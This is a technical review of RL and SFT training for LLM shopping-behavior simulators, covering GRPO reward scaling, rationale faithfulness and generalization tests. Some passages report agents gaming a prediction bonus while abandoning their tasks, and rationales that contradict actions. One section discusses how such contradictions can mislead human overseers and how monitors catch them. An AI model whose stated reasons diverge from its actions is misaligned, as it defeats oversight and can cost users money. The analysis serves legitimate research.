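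The weights would matter most where the model can't tell what the shopper will do. Suppose 70% of shoppers in some situation leave and 30% make the same search, and the model chooses between these two actions. Under Shop-R1's rewards, always leaving earns 0.71 on average and always searching earns 300.7. Training to maximize the average reward would teach the model to search every time.

GRPO would do the opposite. Bay and Yearick show that with two reward levels, the strength of an update depends only on how evenly the group is split between successes and failures. Suppose five of eight outputs leave and three search. They push the model toward leaving if the recorded shopper left, and equally hard toward searching if the shopper searched. Since 70% of the recorded shoppers left, the model learns to leave every time. Multiplying the reward for searches by 1,000 or by a million would not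 change this.

The experiments partly support the derivation. Wang and colleagues found that RL alone led the model to choose too many clicks on reviews, the search button and purchase buttons. A correct click on reviews or the search button earned only 1, a thousandth of the reward for most other clicks. If the weights had worked across prompts, the model should have neglected these clicks. Their frequency in OPeRA, where reviews account for 21% of clicks and the search button for 15%, seems to have mattered more than the weights. The lack of typed text is weaker evidence, because the model may hardly ever have tried typing. Shop-R1 also collapsed without partial credit even though the scaling was still in place, which is consistent with scaling having no effect when there are only two reward levels.

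The other Shop-R1 ablation, which removed the scaling but kept partial credit, is harder to explain. If the formula is right, this change should not have made the model terminate more. The increase might come from chance variation between runs, or the training code might not match the published formula. Training with scaling factors of 1, 10 and 1,000, each with several random seeds, would help settle this.

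### What the weights change within a group

A weight still matters when a group contains more than two reward levels, because it changes how the levels compare. Suppose the shopper searched, and the model produces the exact search, a search with the wrong words, a wrong click and an unreadable output. Shop-R1's rewards give these advantages:

| Output | Advantage with factor 1,000 | Advantage with factor 1 |
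|---|---|---|
| Exact search | +1.73 | +1.50 |
| Search with the wrong words | −0.58 | +0.22 |
| Wrong click | −0.58 | −0.54 |
| Unreadable output | −0.58 | −1.18 |

With a factor of 1,000, the reward depends almost entirely on getting the text right, so the model learns almost nothing about how the three failures differ. A factor of 1 also teaches it that searching was the right type of action and that unreadable output is worse than a wrong click. So in groups that contain an exact match, the large factor weakens the partial credit meant to teach the model about action types.

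In groups where no text is close enough to earn credit, the factor has no effect and the small rewards determine the advantages. If one of four outputs has the right type but the wrong text, and the other three are wrong clicks, the rewards are {1.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5} and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. A reward of a few tenths then affects training as strongly as a reward of 1,000 does in other groups. This is useful when the small reward is for the right type, but a small reward that encouraged something undesirable would have an equally strong effect.

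In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a small bonus to encourage the agent to predict what it would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed mainly in this bonus, and GRPO magnified the difference. The models ended up completing none of the tasks but predicting their next observation perfectly, apparently by staying in predictable situations.

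Reducing the extra reward did not help. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in all three runs the advantages were about the same size and success fell to 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for training without the extra reward. This is direct evidence that GRPO can cancel the effect of a reward's size. However, the rewards differ from those in the shopping experiments, and Wang's software pooled the steps of several attempts when it calculated the spread.

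Reward weights have an effect when two rewards compete in the same group. Tang and colleagues reward whole simulated shopping sessions, adding a reward for a realistic number of clicks and purchases to a weighted reward for choosing products in the right categories. Every session can earn both rewards, so the weight controls the tradeoff between them. Raising it from 1 to 1,000 almost doubled the F1 score for choosing the same products as the real shopper, from 3.65% to 7.19%, but also increased the error in average session length from 0.26 to 2.78 steps.

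Partial credit also helped in that study. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only the exact products the shopper had chosen, the F1 score dropped from 7.19% to 4.90%. This suggests that credit for near misses is useful whatever scale the designer chooses.

### GRPO without the division

If GRPO subtracted the mean reward without also dividing by the standard deviation, larger reward weights would still produce larger advantages on some prompts than on others. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two outputs. GRPO assigns the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, to the rewards {0, 1} and {0, 2}. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 for the first pair and ±1 for the second.

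If Shop-R1 removed the division, the correct search in the group {1001.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5} would have an advantage of about 750 and the correct termination in {0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5} would have one of 0.225, so the search would count more than 3,000 times as much. Dividing all advantages in a training batch by one common number, an option that *ViRA* analyzes, would make them smaller but keep the same ratio. The model would learn little about when shoppers leave. In the situation where 70% of people leave, it would learn to search every time, which is the opposite fault. Anyone who removes the division would need much smaller weights.

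Experiments without the division give mixed results. In Wang's study, removing it raised the success rate from about 1% to 51.6%, roughly the level of training without the extra reward. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call tools. Over five runs, the model trained using GRPO without the division learned to make correct calls about as well as it did with GDPO, the method they propose, but it did not reliably learn the required format.

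Removing the division also weakens learning from prompts that the model rarely gets right. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that ordinary GRPO improved on the hardest ones while the version without division stalled. This matters for clicks and searches, which the SFT model rarely got right.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, then applies the weights and rescales the whole batch. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it improved both correctness and format compared with ordinary GRPO. *MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalizes the parts separately. It proves that under ordinary GRPO, rescaling the parts of a summed reward can reverse which of two outputs the training favors. Separate normalization would cancel a factor of 1,000 inside one part, so a designer who wants to prioritize that part has to apply a weight after normalization.

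Even then, a model may favor the easier reward. Liu and colleagues found that models often kept pursuing the easier of two goals even when the harder one had a larger weight. It worked better to grant the easier reward only if the output also met a threshold on the harder goal. In a shopping task, a designer could reward confidence only when the action is correct. The same condition would defeat the purpose of giving credit for the right action type, which is to help the model learn before it can find the exact button or query.

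### Why penalties can be unstable

Zhang and colleagues' proof that zero and negative rewards are equivalent seems to conflict with Customer-R1. When training with RL alone, Wang and colleagues gave wrong clicks a reward of 0 instead of −1 because negative rewards had made training unstable.

The two results are compatible because the proof covers only changes that shift and rescale every reward in a group in the same way, whereas Customer-R1 penalized only wrong clicks. *SetGRPO* (2026), which studies how the scoring of outputs affects GRPO, likewise distinguishes rescaling a whole group, which leaves the training signal unchanged, from adjusting the rewards of particular responses, which can alter it.

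Suppose the shopper typed a query and the model produced three wrong clicks and one termination, all in valid JSON. Without a penalty, all four outputs earn the format reward of 1, so the group has no effect on training. With the penalty, the rewards are {0, 0, 0, 1}. The wrong clicks get an advantage of −0.58 and the termination gets +1.73, so training strongly encourages terminating as if it were correct, although it is also a mistake.

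Groups with no match are common early in RL without SFT. At the untrained model's accuracy, more than half of groups of eight would contain no match. After SFT, the share could be as low as 3%, though it would be higher if some examples are harder than others. When a group contains a match worth 1,000 or 2,000, a penalty of 1 is negligible. This could explain why Wang and colleagues were able to keep the penalty after SFT, but it is a guess because they don't describe the instability in detail.

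### Giving rare actions more weight

A designer who wants rare actions to count for more can train on them more often. Tang and colleagues do this in SFT because they expect a model trained on the original mix to collapse to common actions such as scrolling. They sample each action type in proportion to its frequency raised to the power 0.3. Applied to the filtered OPeRA data, this rule would change the mix as follows:

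| Action type | Original share | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 86.3% | 52% |
| Text input | 10.2% | 28% |
| Terminate | 3.6% | 20% |

Resampling works across prompts, so GRPO's division within each group can't cancel it. In RL, a designer could get a similar effect by multiplying a group's advantages by a weight for the recorded action type after the division. Neither Shop-R1 nor Customer-R1 reports trying this.

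Both methods can distort a simulator's behavior. Terminations are more than five times as common in the resampled mix as in real sessions, so a model trained on it will tend to overestimate the probability that a shopper will leave when the context is ambiguous. That may be acceptable if the model would otherwise never terminate, but a designer would have to check the final model against the original mix of actions.

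## What the rationale adds and what it explains

A written rationale could lead the model to a better action, and it could also show a reader why the model acted. In the shopping experiments, models trained with rationales usually predict actions somewhat better than models trained without them. The evidence that rationales explain the actions is much weaker, because Claude invented most of the training rationales after seeing the action, and the RL stage never checks whether a stated reason is true.

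### Accuracy with and without rationales

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ShopCART in two versions, one with Claude's rationales and one with the actions alone:

| Model | Exact match, actions only | Exact match, with rationales | Purchase F1, actions only | Purchase F1, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.53% | 11.88% | 22.88% | 28.52% |
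| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.03% | 16.06% | 5.67% | 27.69% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.13% | 7.53% | 10.44% | 15.08% |

With rationales, exact match rose for four models and fell for two. The average gain is just over 2 points, but it comes entirely from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, which did unusually badly without rationales. The other four models lost 1 point on average. Since results can vary by several points between training runs, the accuracy figures are weak evidence that rationales help.

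The purchase scores are more convincing because they rose for all six models. Always predicting a purchase at the last step would score about 24%. Only one model beats that when trained on actions alone, compared with five when trained with rationales.

However, the version with rationales also changes the model's input, which includes Claude's reason for every earlier step. These reasons could reveal what the shopper does next. The prompt contains a customer's "shopping journey" and the instruction "For each action in the input, output a rationale," so Claude may have seen later steps when it explained earlier ones. If Claude saw that the shopper later searched for "disney gift card", it could have explained the first search, for "disney gift", with "I'm looking for a gift card". The trained model's input would then contain the answer. Lu and colleagues do not report a test for this leak.

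Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Customer-R1. These are the exact-match results on OPeRA:

| Training | Persona and rationales | Persona removed | Rationales removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 7.32% | 10.20% | 4.10% |
| RL alone | 24.72% | 26.27% | 12.64% |
| SFT | 35.14% | 35.37% | 32.04% |
| SFT, then RL | 39.58% | 37.80% | 34.15% |

The paper describes the last column as "further removing" the rationales, which suggests that the persona was missing there too. If so, the middle column is the right comparison, and rationales add 3.3 points after SFT, 3.7 after SFT and RL, and 13.6 after RL alone.

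The large effect for RL alone doesn't come from a better choice of action type, because macro-F1 stayed at 31.2% and both versions clicked almost every time. The rationales must have helped the model choose what to click on. But this experiment removed rationales from both the input and the output, so the benefit could come from reading past rationales instead of writing a new one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that removing rationales is harmful in every setup, which is true for exact match but not for every score. Compared with the middle column, removing rationales raised the session-outcome score from 60.95% to 71.38% after SFT and from 59.73% to 67.37% after SFT and RL. Lu and colleagues found the opposite for purchases on ShopCART.

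Reasons from real shoppers made little difference to prompted models. In the original OPeRA benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested four models on inputs without the persona, then also removed the shoppers' past reasons. Removing the reasons changed exact match by less than a point for every model, lowering it for two and raising it for two. However, shoppers had explained few of their steps, so there were few reasons to remove.

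A cleaner test would keep the input the same and vary only whether the model writes a rationale before acting. Lu and colleagues say that their setup makes this difficult, because their models learned to write the rationale and the action in separate turns.

Outside shopping, reasoning before an answer doesn't always improve predictions. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with its "Thinking" version on predicting actions in phone apps. Across four ways of presenting the task, the Thinking version scored between 0.4 points lower and 1.8 points higher. ShopMind's results on rationales are also mixed.

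*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT on the shares alone gave a mean squared error of 0.0144 on new gambles. RL with several hundred tokens of reasoning gave 0.0148, which is not significantly different. With a weaker 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, RL did much worse than SFT (0.0526 against 0.0162). The Gemma model failed to compare the gambles' expected values in its reasoning, so reasoning can make predictions worse when the model doesn't reason well enough.

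### Reasons written after the fact

In an example from Lu and colleagues, a shopper clicks on a filter for products with four stars or more. The reason Claude generated afterwards is that the shopper wants comfortable clothing and is therefore looking for high ratings. That is plausible, but the shopper might equally have clicked out of habit or to shorten a long list.

The prompt gave Claude the reason for one action, `terminate`, which it defined as "you didn't find any desired product" and decided to leave. Real shoppers also leave because the phone rings, they want to compare prices elsewhere, or they have found out what they wanted to know. These cases look the same in the log, and the prompt gives them all the same explanation. This affects more than 27,000 sessions in the data of Lu and colleagues.

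SFT then teaches the model to write reasons of this kind. Suppose a company tests a new page design on simulated shoppers and checks their rationales to learn why they left. It will probably read that the shoppers didn't find a suitable product, even if the real problem is the delivery charge. The company would then mistake an assumption from the prompt for a finding about its customers.

Lu and colleagues distinguish accuracy-oriented reasoning, which is good if it leads to better predictions, from cognition-oriented reasoning, which is good if it reproduces how people think. They say their rationales are of the first kind. For simulated interviews or models of human thought, they recommend training on recordings of real people thinking aloud. They used some such recordings as examples for Claude. This may make Claude's reasons sound more natural, but it doesn't make them true of a particular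 shopper.

Asking shoppers directly for their reasons is better. OPeRA did this with a pop-up window right after they acted, which left them little time to forget. Zhang and colleagues point out that such reports can still leave out implicit or unconscious factors.

A rationale can also be right or wrong about the model itself. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output. A model could give the shopper's true reason but choose the action because of the button's position on the page. It could also accurately describe why it chose the action but be wrong about the shopper. Claude started with the action and then wrote the reason, but this doesn't settle whether the trained model's rationales are faithful, because the trained model writes the rationale first and the rationale can influence the action.

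### How an action-only reward changes rationales

In RL, the reward depends on the action, but training changes the probability of the whole output, including the rationale. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the "disney gift" step. In one, it writes "This card looks right, I'll open it" but then searches for "disney gift card". In the other three, it writes "I should search for gift cards" but then clicks on a product. Only the first action matches the log, so the first attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The update makes the rationale that contradicts the logged action more likely and the sensible ones less likely.

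Over many attempts, such accidents should average out. For an exact-match reward of 1 or 0, and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average advantage of an output with rationale $r$ is

$$p(a^* \mid q, r) - p(a^* \mid q).$$

A rationale's average advantage is the probability of the shopper's action after that rationale, minus the action's overall probability. In the earlier example, the model makes the right search 60% of the time after "These results are too broad", 10% of the time after "This card looks fine" and 25% of the time overall. The first rationale has an average advantage of +0.35 and the second has −0.15. RL therefore favors rationales that lead to the recorded action, which is one way it can improve reasoning without example rationales to copy.

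If the rationales do not affect how likely the model is to take each action, however, every rationale has an average advantage of zero. The reward then does nothing to keep the rationales specific, sensible or even readable, and they can drift through random variation or as a side effect of other updates. Shop-R1's KL penalty limits this drift only weakly.

Even when the action depends on the rationale, the reward favors text that leads to the right action, whether or not the text is true. If shoppers often leave after seeing a high delivery charge, "I can't find anything I like" will earn the same reward as "Delivery is too expensive" if both lead the model to terminate.

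### Shop-R1's reward for confidence

Zhang and colleagues wanted some feedback on the rationale in RL without using Claude's text as the answer. They chose self-certainty, a score for how confident the model is while it writes:

$$s(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{N\,|V|} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big( \log |V| + \sum_{i} p_{ij} \log p_{ij} \Big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the rationale, $|V|$ is the size of the model's vocabulary, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives token $i$ at position $j$. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution. It is zero if every token is equally likely and highest if the model is certain of the next token.

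With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this divergence is 11.9 when the model is certain, 11.2 when it is split evenly between two tokens and 5.0 when it is split evenly among a thousand. The formula has no term for the page, the shopper or the action, so a stock phrase can score higher than a specific reason because each of its words is easy to predict. After SFT, a model may well be very confident when it writes that it didn't find a suitable product, because it has seen Claude give that reason for thousands of terminations. The reward would then make the phrase more likely regardless of why people left.

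The measured effect of this reward is small. Removing it lowered exact match from 27.72% to 26.93%, a difference of 15 steps out of 1,879 and well within sampling noise. Removing it also raised the share of steps with the right action type from 36.40% to 37.25% and action-type F1 from 31.28% to 33.74%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward mainly helps with the text of an action, such as the button name, but a difference of 15 steps is too small to establish that. They do not report whether the reward made the rationales more accurate.

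### Thought collapse

In some RL experiments, the reasoning deteriorated badly. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents that see images to play the card game from Chu and colleagues' study, in which the player combines the values of four cards in a formula that equals 24. At each step, the agent looked at the cards and the formula so far, wrote a thought and added a number or an operator. The reward depended only on the actions, with 10 points for a correct formula and −1 for an illegal move or a wrong formula.

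During RL, the agent began to write nearly the same thought regardless of the cards. In one example, it repeatedly decided to add a 10 to the formula in situations that called for different moves. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. It occurred with a 13-billion-parameter model as well as the 7-billion one, and training for twice as long did not fix it.

Their remedy combines SFT and RL. At each step, GPT-4o checks the agent's thought and rewrites it if necessary. The agent then learns the corrected thoughts through SFT and the actions through RL. The success rates were:

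| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model, after initial SFT | 3.0% |
| RL on actions | 2.5% |
| SFT on corrected thoughts | 11.0% |
| Both together (GTR) | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o with the same tools | 13.5% |

GTR did better than either method alone and better than GPT-4o, the model that supplied the corrections. But GPT-4o could call a program that solves the card game, so its corrected thoughts also contained information about good moves. Without that program, the corrections did not improve the agent's performance, so the gain doesn't come only from keeping the thoughts varied and coherent.

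Two simpler remedies failed. Having a model score the agent's thoughts raised its average reward somewhat, but not its success rate. When the weight of the SFT part was gradually reduced during training, the collapse returned.

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of reward for the thoughts. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) gives the same explanation, and replaces the expensive outside corrector with a teacher made by merging checkpoints from the agent's own training run. But an action-only reward doesn't always cause collapse. Wei and colleagues rarely saw it on simpler card games, and RL on actions raised success in one of them from 59.5% to 90.5%. Collapse seems most likely when the agent hardly ever succeeds, because the reward then provides little information about which thoughts are useful.

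Shopping models that start from SFT succeed more often than that, and they predict one step at a time, so they may be less prone to collapse. Neither Shop-R1 nor Customer-R1 reports how varied its rationales remained during RL. The accuracy figures might not reveal a problem, because a model whose predictions don't depend on its rationales can stay accurate while the rationales get worse.

### Rationales that contradict the action

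*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies how often phone agents reason one way and act another. For each step, it checks whether the agent's action was correct and whether its reasoning implied the correct action. In an execution gap, the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent does something else. In the shopping example, this would happen if the agent wrote "I should search for gift cards" and then clicked instead. In a reasoning gap, the agent takes the correct action although its reasoning implies something else, as it would if it wrote "This card looks right" and then ran the correct search.

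In tests of three families of agents on three datasets, both gaps were common, and execution gaps occurred more often than reasoning gaps. Larger models had fewer gaps overall, but even the largest had sizable execution gaps.

Dong and colleagues gave the reasoning, the screen and the history to another model to find out which action the reasoning implied. The model needs the screen to interpret phrases such as "click the confirm button below". But when the reasoning is vague, the model might work out the right action from the screen instead, which would make some execution gaps look larger than they are. Dong and colleagues checked the method against human judgments on a sample of 1,800 steps, keeping only those on which two annotators agreed. This excludes many of the ambiguous cases where the method is most likely to fail.

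*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) classifies 108 cases in which a phone agent's reasoning and action disagreed. In 66 (61%), the agent took the wrong type of action, so most of the mismatches were not just errors in locating a button on the screen. In 40 (37%), it chose the wrong target, and in the other two, the action was invalid.

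RL can directly reward agreement between the rationale and the action. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) gives each output a score $s$ from −1 to 1 and turns it into a reward of $(s+1)/2$. The score is positive when the action fits the agent's stated intention and negative when it contradicts it, such as when the agent says it will type and then clicks. If the thought is too vague to check, the score is about zero and the reward is about 0.5.

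Vague thoughts are thus safer than contradictory ones, though specific thoughts that fit the action get the highest reward. The reward makes the text and the action agree, but the text may still be unfaithful, because the agent could choose an action for some other reason and write a thought that fits it. In the shopping example, "This card looks right" is consistent with a click on the card, even though the real shopper searched again.

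### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues did this with their model of choices between gambles. They removed the final prediction from each model's output, gave the remaining reasoning to another model and let that model finish. These are the mean squared errors:

| Source of the reasoning | Untrained model predicts | RL-trained model predicts |
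|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0694 | 0.0695 |
| RL-trained model | 0.0212 | 0.0148 |

The error depends mainly on which model wrote the reasoning. When given the untrained model's reasoning, the RL-trained model did no better than the untrained model, so its predictions depend on the text before them. But the reasoning often ended with a forecast, and Zhu and colleagues describe removing only the final JSON, so the model given the reasoning may in some cases have copied a number from it.

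They also asked the SFT models to reason step by step and gave that reasoning to the untrained model. This didn't help, with errors of 0.0785 and 0.0728 for two versions of SFT. The SFT models had learned only to predict the shares, so this is not a fair comparison of SFT and RL as ways to teach reasoning. Lu and colleagues' SFT, by contrast, trains on written reasons.

The most revealing experiments used artificial data, so the researchers knew exactly what determined the choices. In one dataset, people's choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had, and most people preferred the simpler one. The RL-trained model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Complexity rose from about the 16th to about the 6th most common reason it gave, but several reasons that had no influence on the choices were still more common. Zhu and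 colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which asked the model to explain human decisions.

The experiment shows that nearly perfect predictions can come with mostly wrong explanations of people's behavior. A reader who didn't know the rule would have learned something about it from the reasoning, but would also have learned several false ideas. With real shoppers, nobody knows the rule, so the false reasons would be much harder to spot.

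Another dataset contained random choices, which no reasoning could help predict. The model learned to answer 50% every time, and its reasoning degenerated into nonsense in several languages. This fits the formula for the average advantage, because the reward does nothing to keep the text meaningful when no rationale improves the prediction.

In a small study, 20 participants judged the RL-trained model's reasoning on the real data more reasonable than the untrained model's in 61.5% of comparisons. But readers can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, and the reasons Claude invented for shoppers are also plausible.

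None of these experiments compares how faithful rationales are after SFT on written reasons and after RL on the same task. One could make that comparison on ShopCART by removing any mention of the action from the rationales, then swapping them between the SFT model and the model with additional RL. If RL makes the model rely more on its rationales, the swap should change more of its actions than of the SFT model's.

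### Reading rationales to oversee an agent

Someone who approves an agent's actions should check the action before the rationale. Suppose the agent writes "I'll remove this item from the cart" but clicks "buy now". A person who reads only the rationale would unknowingly approve a purchase. Dong and colleagues warn about this kind of over-trust, which could cost users money.

An automatic check can flag contradictions, but it will also raise false alarms. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* tests such checks on 648 cases, half of them contradictory. The model GUI-Owl-32B scored about 88%. Suppose it were 88% accurate on both kinds of case and 50 of an agent's 1,000 steps were contradictory. It would catch 44 of them but also flag 114 consistent steps, so 72% of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable for purchases and deletions,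 where a mistake does more harm, but not for every click.

Agreement between a rationale and the action is only weak evidence that the rationale is faithful, especially if training rewarded agreement. Such a reward could remove visible contradictions, which are a useful warning sign, without making the rationales more faithful.

An overseer can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. If a simulated shopper leaves because "delivery is too expensive", the overseer can set the delivery charge to zero and rerun the step many times. If the model leaves just as often, the charge probably wasn't what made it leave. If it leaves less often, the charge affects the model, though only data from real customers can show whether it affects them the same way.

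Rationales can help people make decisions even if they are not faithful. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write explanations that lead readers to good decisions. It first trains a simulator on 21,000 human decisions about 2,712 texts, then rewards explanations based on the simulator's predictions of how readers will respond. This goal is sensible when someone can establish which decisions are good. The method is riskier for overseeing an agent whose motives are in question, because it rewards an explanation for its effect on the reader, not for describing how the agent chose.

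## Tests under changed rules

A shopping model gets the same instructions and action names at every training step. If developers later rename `click` to `select` and say so in the prompt, a model that has stopped using the instructions will keep writing `click`. Chu and colleagues tested such changes in their card-game study. Its title claim, that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes, has become a popular summary of how the two methods differ. Later studies confirm that SFT can fail badly under new rules, but the failure depends on the training data and the length of training. Much of RL's advantage seems to be that it preserves abilities the model already had.

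### Face cards and compass directions

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. One is the card game of making 24. Under the rule in the training prompt, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test deliberately differs from the training data. Its prompt has them count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer under the old rule is $10 \times 3 - 6 \div 1$. Under the new rule, a correct answer is $6 \times (13 - 1) \div 3$.

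In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. During training, it turns with commands such as `turn_direction(north)`. In the test, it has to write `turn_direction(left)` or `turn_direction(slightly right)` instead. The commands `forward()` and `stop()` stay the same. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

All the runs began with a Llama model that had already been through some SFT to stabilize its output format. From there, Chu and colleagues continued either with more SFT or with PPO, an older RL algorithm than GRPO, using the same amount of computation. These are the scores under the new rules:

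| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered them. The card scores are the share of hands solved, but the navigation scores are the share of individual steps the model got right. A model that gets 45% of steps right would complete about one in 3,000 ten-step routes if its errors were independent. No image model completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

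Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. After training on black cards, RL raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training in New York, RL raised the score on routes in nine cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, and the percentages match 3 routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. RL's gain is large even for such a small test, but SFT's loss is only one route.

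### What lies behind these scores

The comparison continues training the same SFT model with either RL or more SFT, so it doesn't show that RL can replace SFT. The starting model could already use the new direction words, getting 80.8% of steps right in the text version, and more SFT destroyed that ability.

The navigation test is especially hard for a model that keeps using its old action names, because the rule change affects the actions themselves. In training, a run ends after two failed attempts at a step, and the routes in the published examples all begin with a turn. If the test used the same stopping rule, a model that could work out the route but wrote `north` instead of `left` would fail at the first step and never reach the `forward()` steps. A score of 1.3% would then not necessarily mean that the model navigates poorly.

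RL's gain in the card game is small. Jin and colleagues, whose follow-up studies appear below, tested the same game on 234 hands. With that many hands, RL's rise from 11.5% to 15.0% would be eight more hands, about one standard error. The fall from 11.5% to 3.4% after SFT would be 19 hands, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The model also had several tries at each hand, with feedback on its errors, and needed to succeed only once. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries, RL's gain under the new rule was 0.48 points with one try, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. The model presumably learned from RL, in part, how to use feedback. A shopping model predicts each action once and gets no feedback, so the one-try result is the most relevant to it.

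With equal computation, SFT also trains on more data than RL, because RL uses much of its computation to generate attempts. Chu and colleagues estimate that an RL run on the card game uses about three times as much computation per training token as SFT. The SFT model therefore trains on about three times as many tokens, all of them under the old rule.

Chu and colleagues tested whether better data would help by training one SFT model on examples that included mistakes and corrections. The model still got worse under the new rule. They concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself and not from its data, but face cards counted as 10 in these examples too.

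### Fixed prompts and worked reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the problem was that the rules in the prompt never changed, so the model could learn to ignore them. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained the Sokoban model with the commands up, down, left and right, then tested it with those commands replaced by numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

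To check their explanation, Lin and colleagues built "fake" tests in which the prompt gave the new rule but the scoring still followed the old one, so a model that ignored the prompt would do well. After SFT on answers alone, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 93% of the fake Sokoban puzzles and none of the renamed puzzles scored by the new rule. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 68% of the fake card hands, close to its 71% under the original rule, and none when the scoring counted face cards as 5 or 7. These models could still solve the tasks, but they answered according to the old rules.

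The explanation doesn't cover every case. The Qwen model solved about a quarter of the card hands under those new values but only 1% of the fake ones, so it wasn't simply sticking to the old rule.

Lin and colleagues then made two changes to the SFT data. They varied the rules, by giving the four Sokoban commands random names in every example and the face cards several different sets of values, always explained in the prompt. They also added worked reasoning before each answer. These are the success rates for the Qwen model:

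| Training | Sokoban, old names | Sokoban, new names (average) | Sokoban, larger with two boxes | Cards, face cards 10 | Cards, face cards 5 | Cards, face cards 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| with varied rules | 91% | 88% | 9% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| with reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| with both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
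| Brief SFT, then RL | 90% | 67% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

SFT with both varied rules and worked reasoning beats RL in every column. Varied rules account for most of the improvement on renamed Sokoban commands, but they barely help on their own in the last column, which is Chu and colleagues' card test. That test combines a new rule with unfamiliar numbers. The model can learn to read the new values, but it has never done arithmetic with 11, 12 or 13, and the worked reasoning helps with that.

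This is good evidence that models trained with SFT can handle new rules, but weaker evidence that RL is unnecessary. The worked reasoning came from a larger Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones, so the SFT models were learning indirectly from RL. The RL models got only ten steps of SFT on this reasoning before they started learning from their own attempts.

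For every method, Lin and colleagues also report the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests, including those with new rules. A developer who doesn't know how the rules will change can't choose a checkpoint this way.

A shopping model already has some protection against changed rules, because it has to read the element names on each page. But SFT does not require it to read the part of the prompt that describes the action types and JSON fields. Developers could follow Lin and colleagues and give `click`, `type_and_submit` and `terminate` random names in each training session. This would take little work, because the correct output changes in a known way.

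### Training length, data quality and model ability

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether SFT on mathematics improves performance in other subjects. They trained on about 20,000 problems with long worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with the right answer.

After one pass over the data, transfer was weak, as earlier studies had reported. With more passes, scores on code, science and instruction following often dipped and then rose above their starting level. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Excessive training, with twice the learning rate, no learning-rate decay and 16 passes, lowered performance broadly, even in mathematics.

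The content of the examples mattered as much. These are the final scores for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Code | Science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
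| An arithmetic game, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

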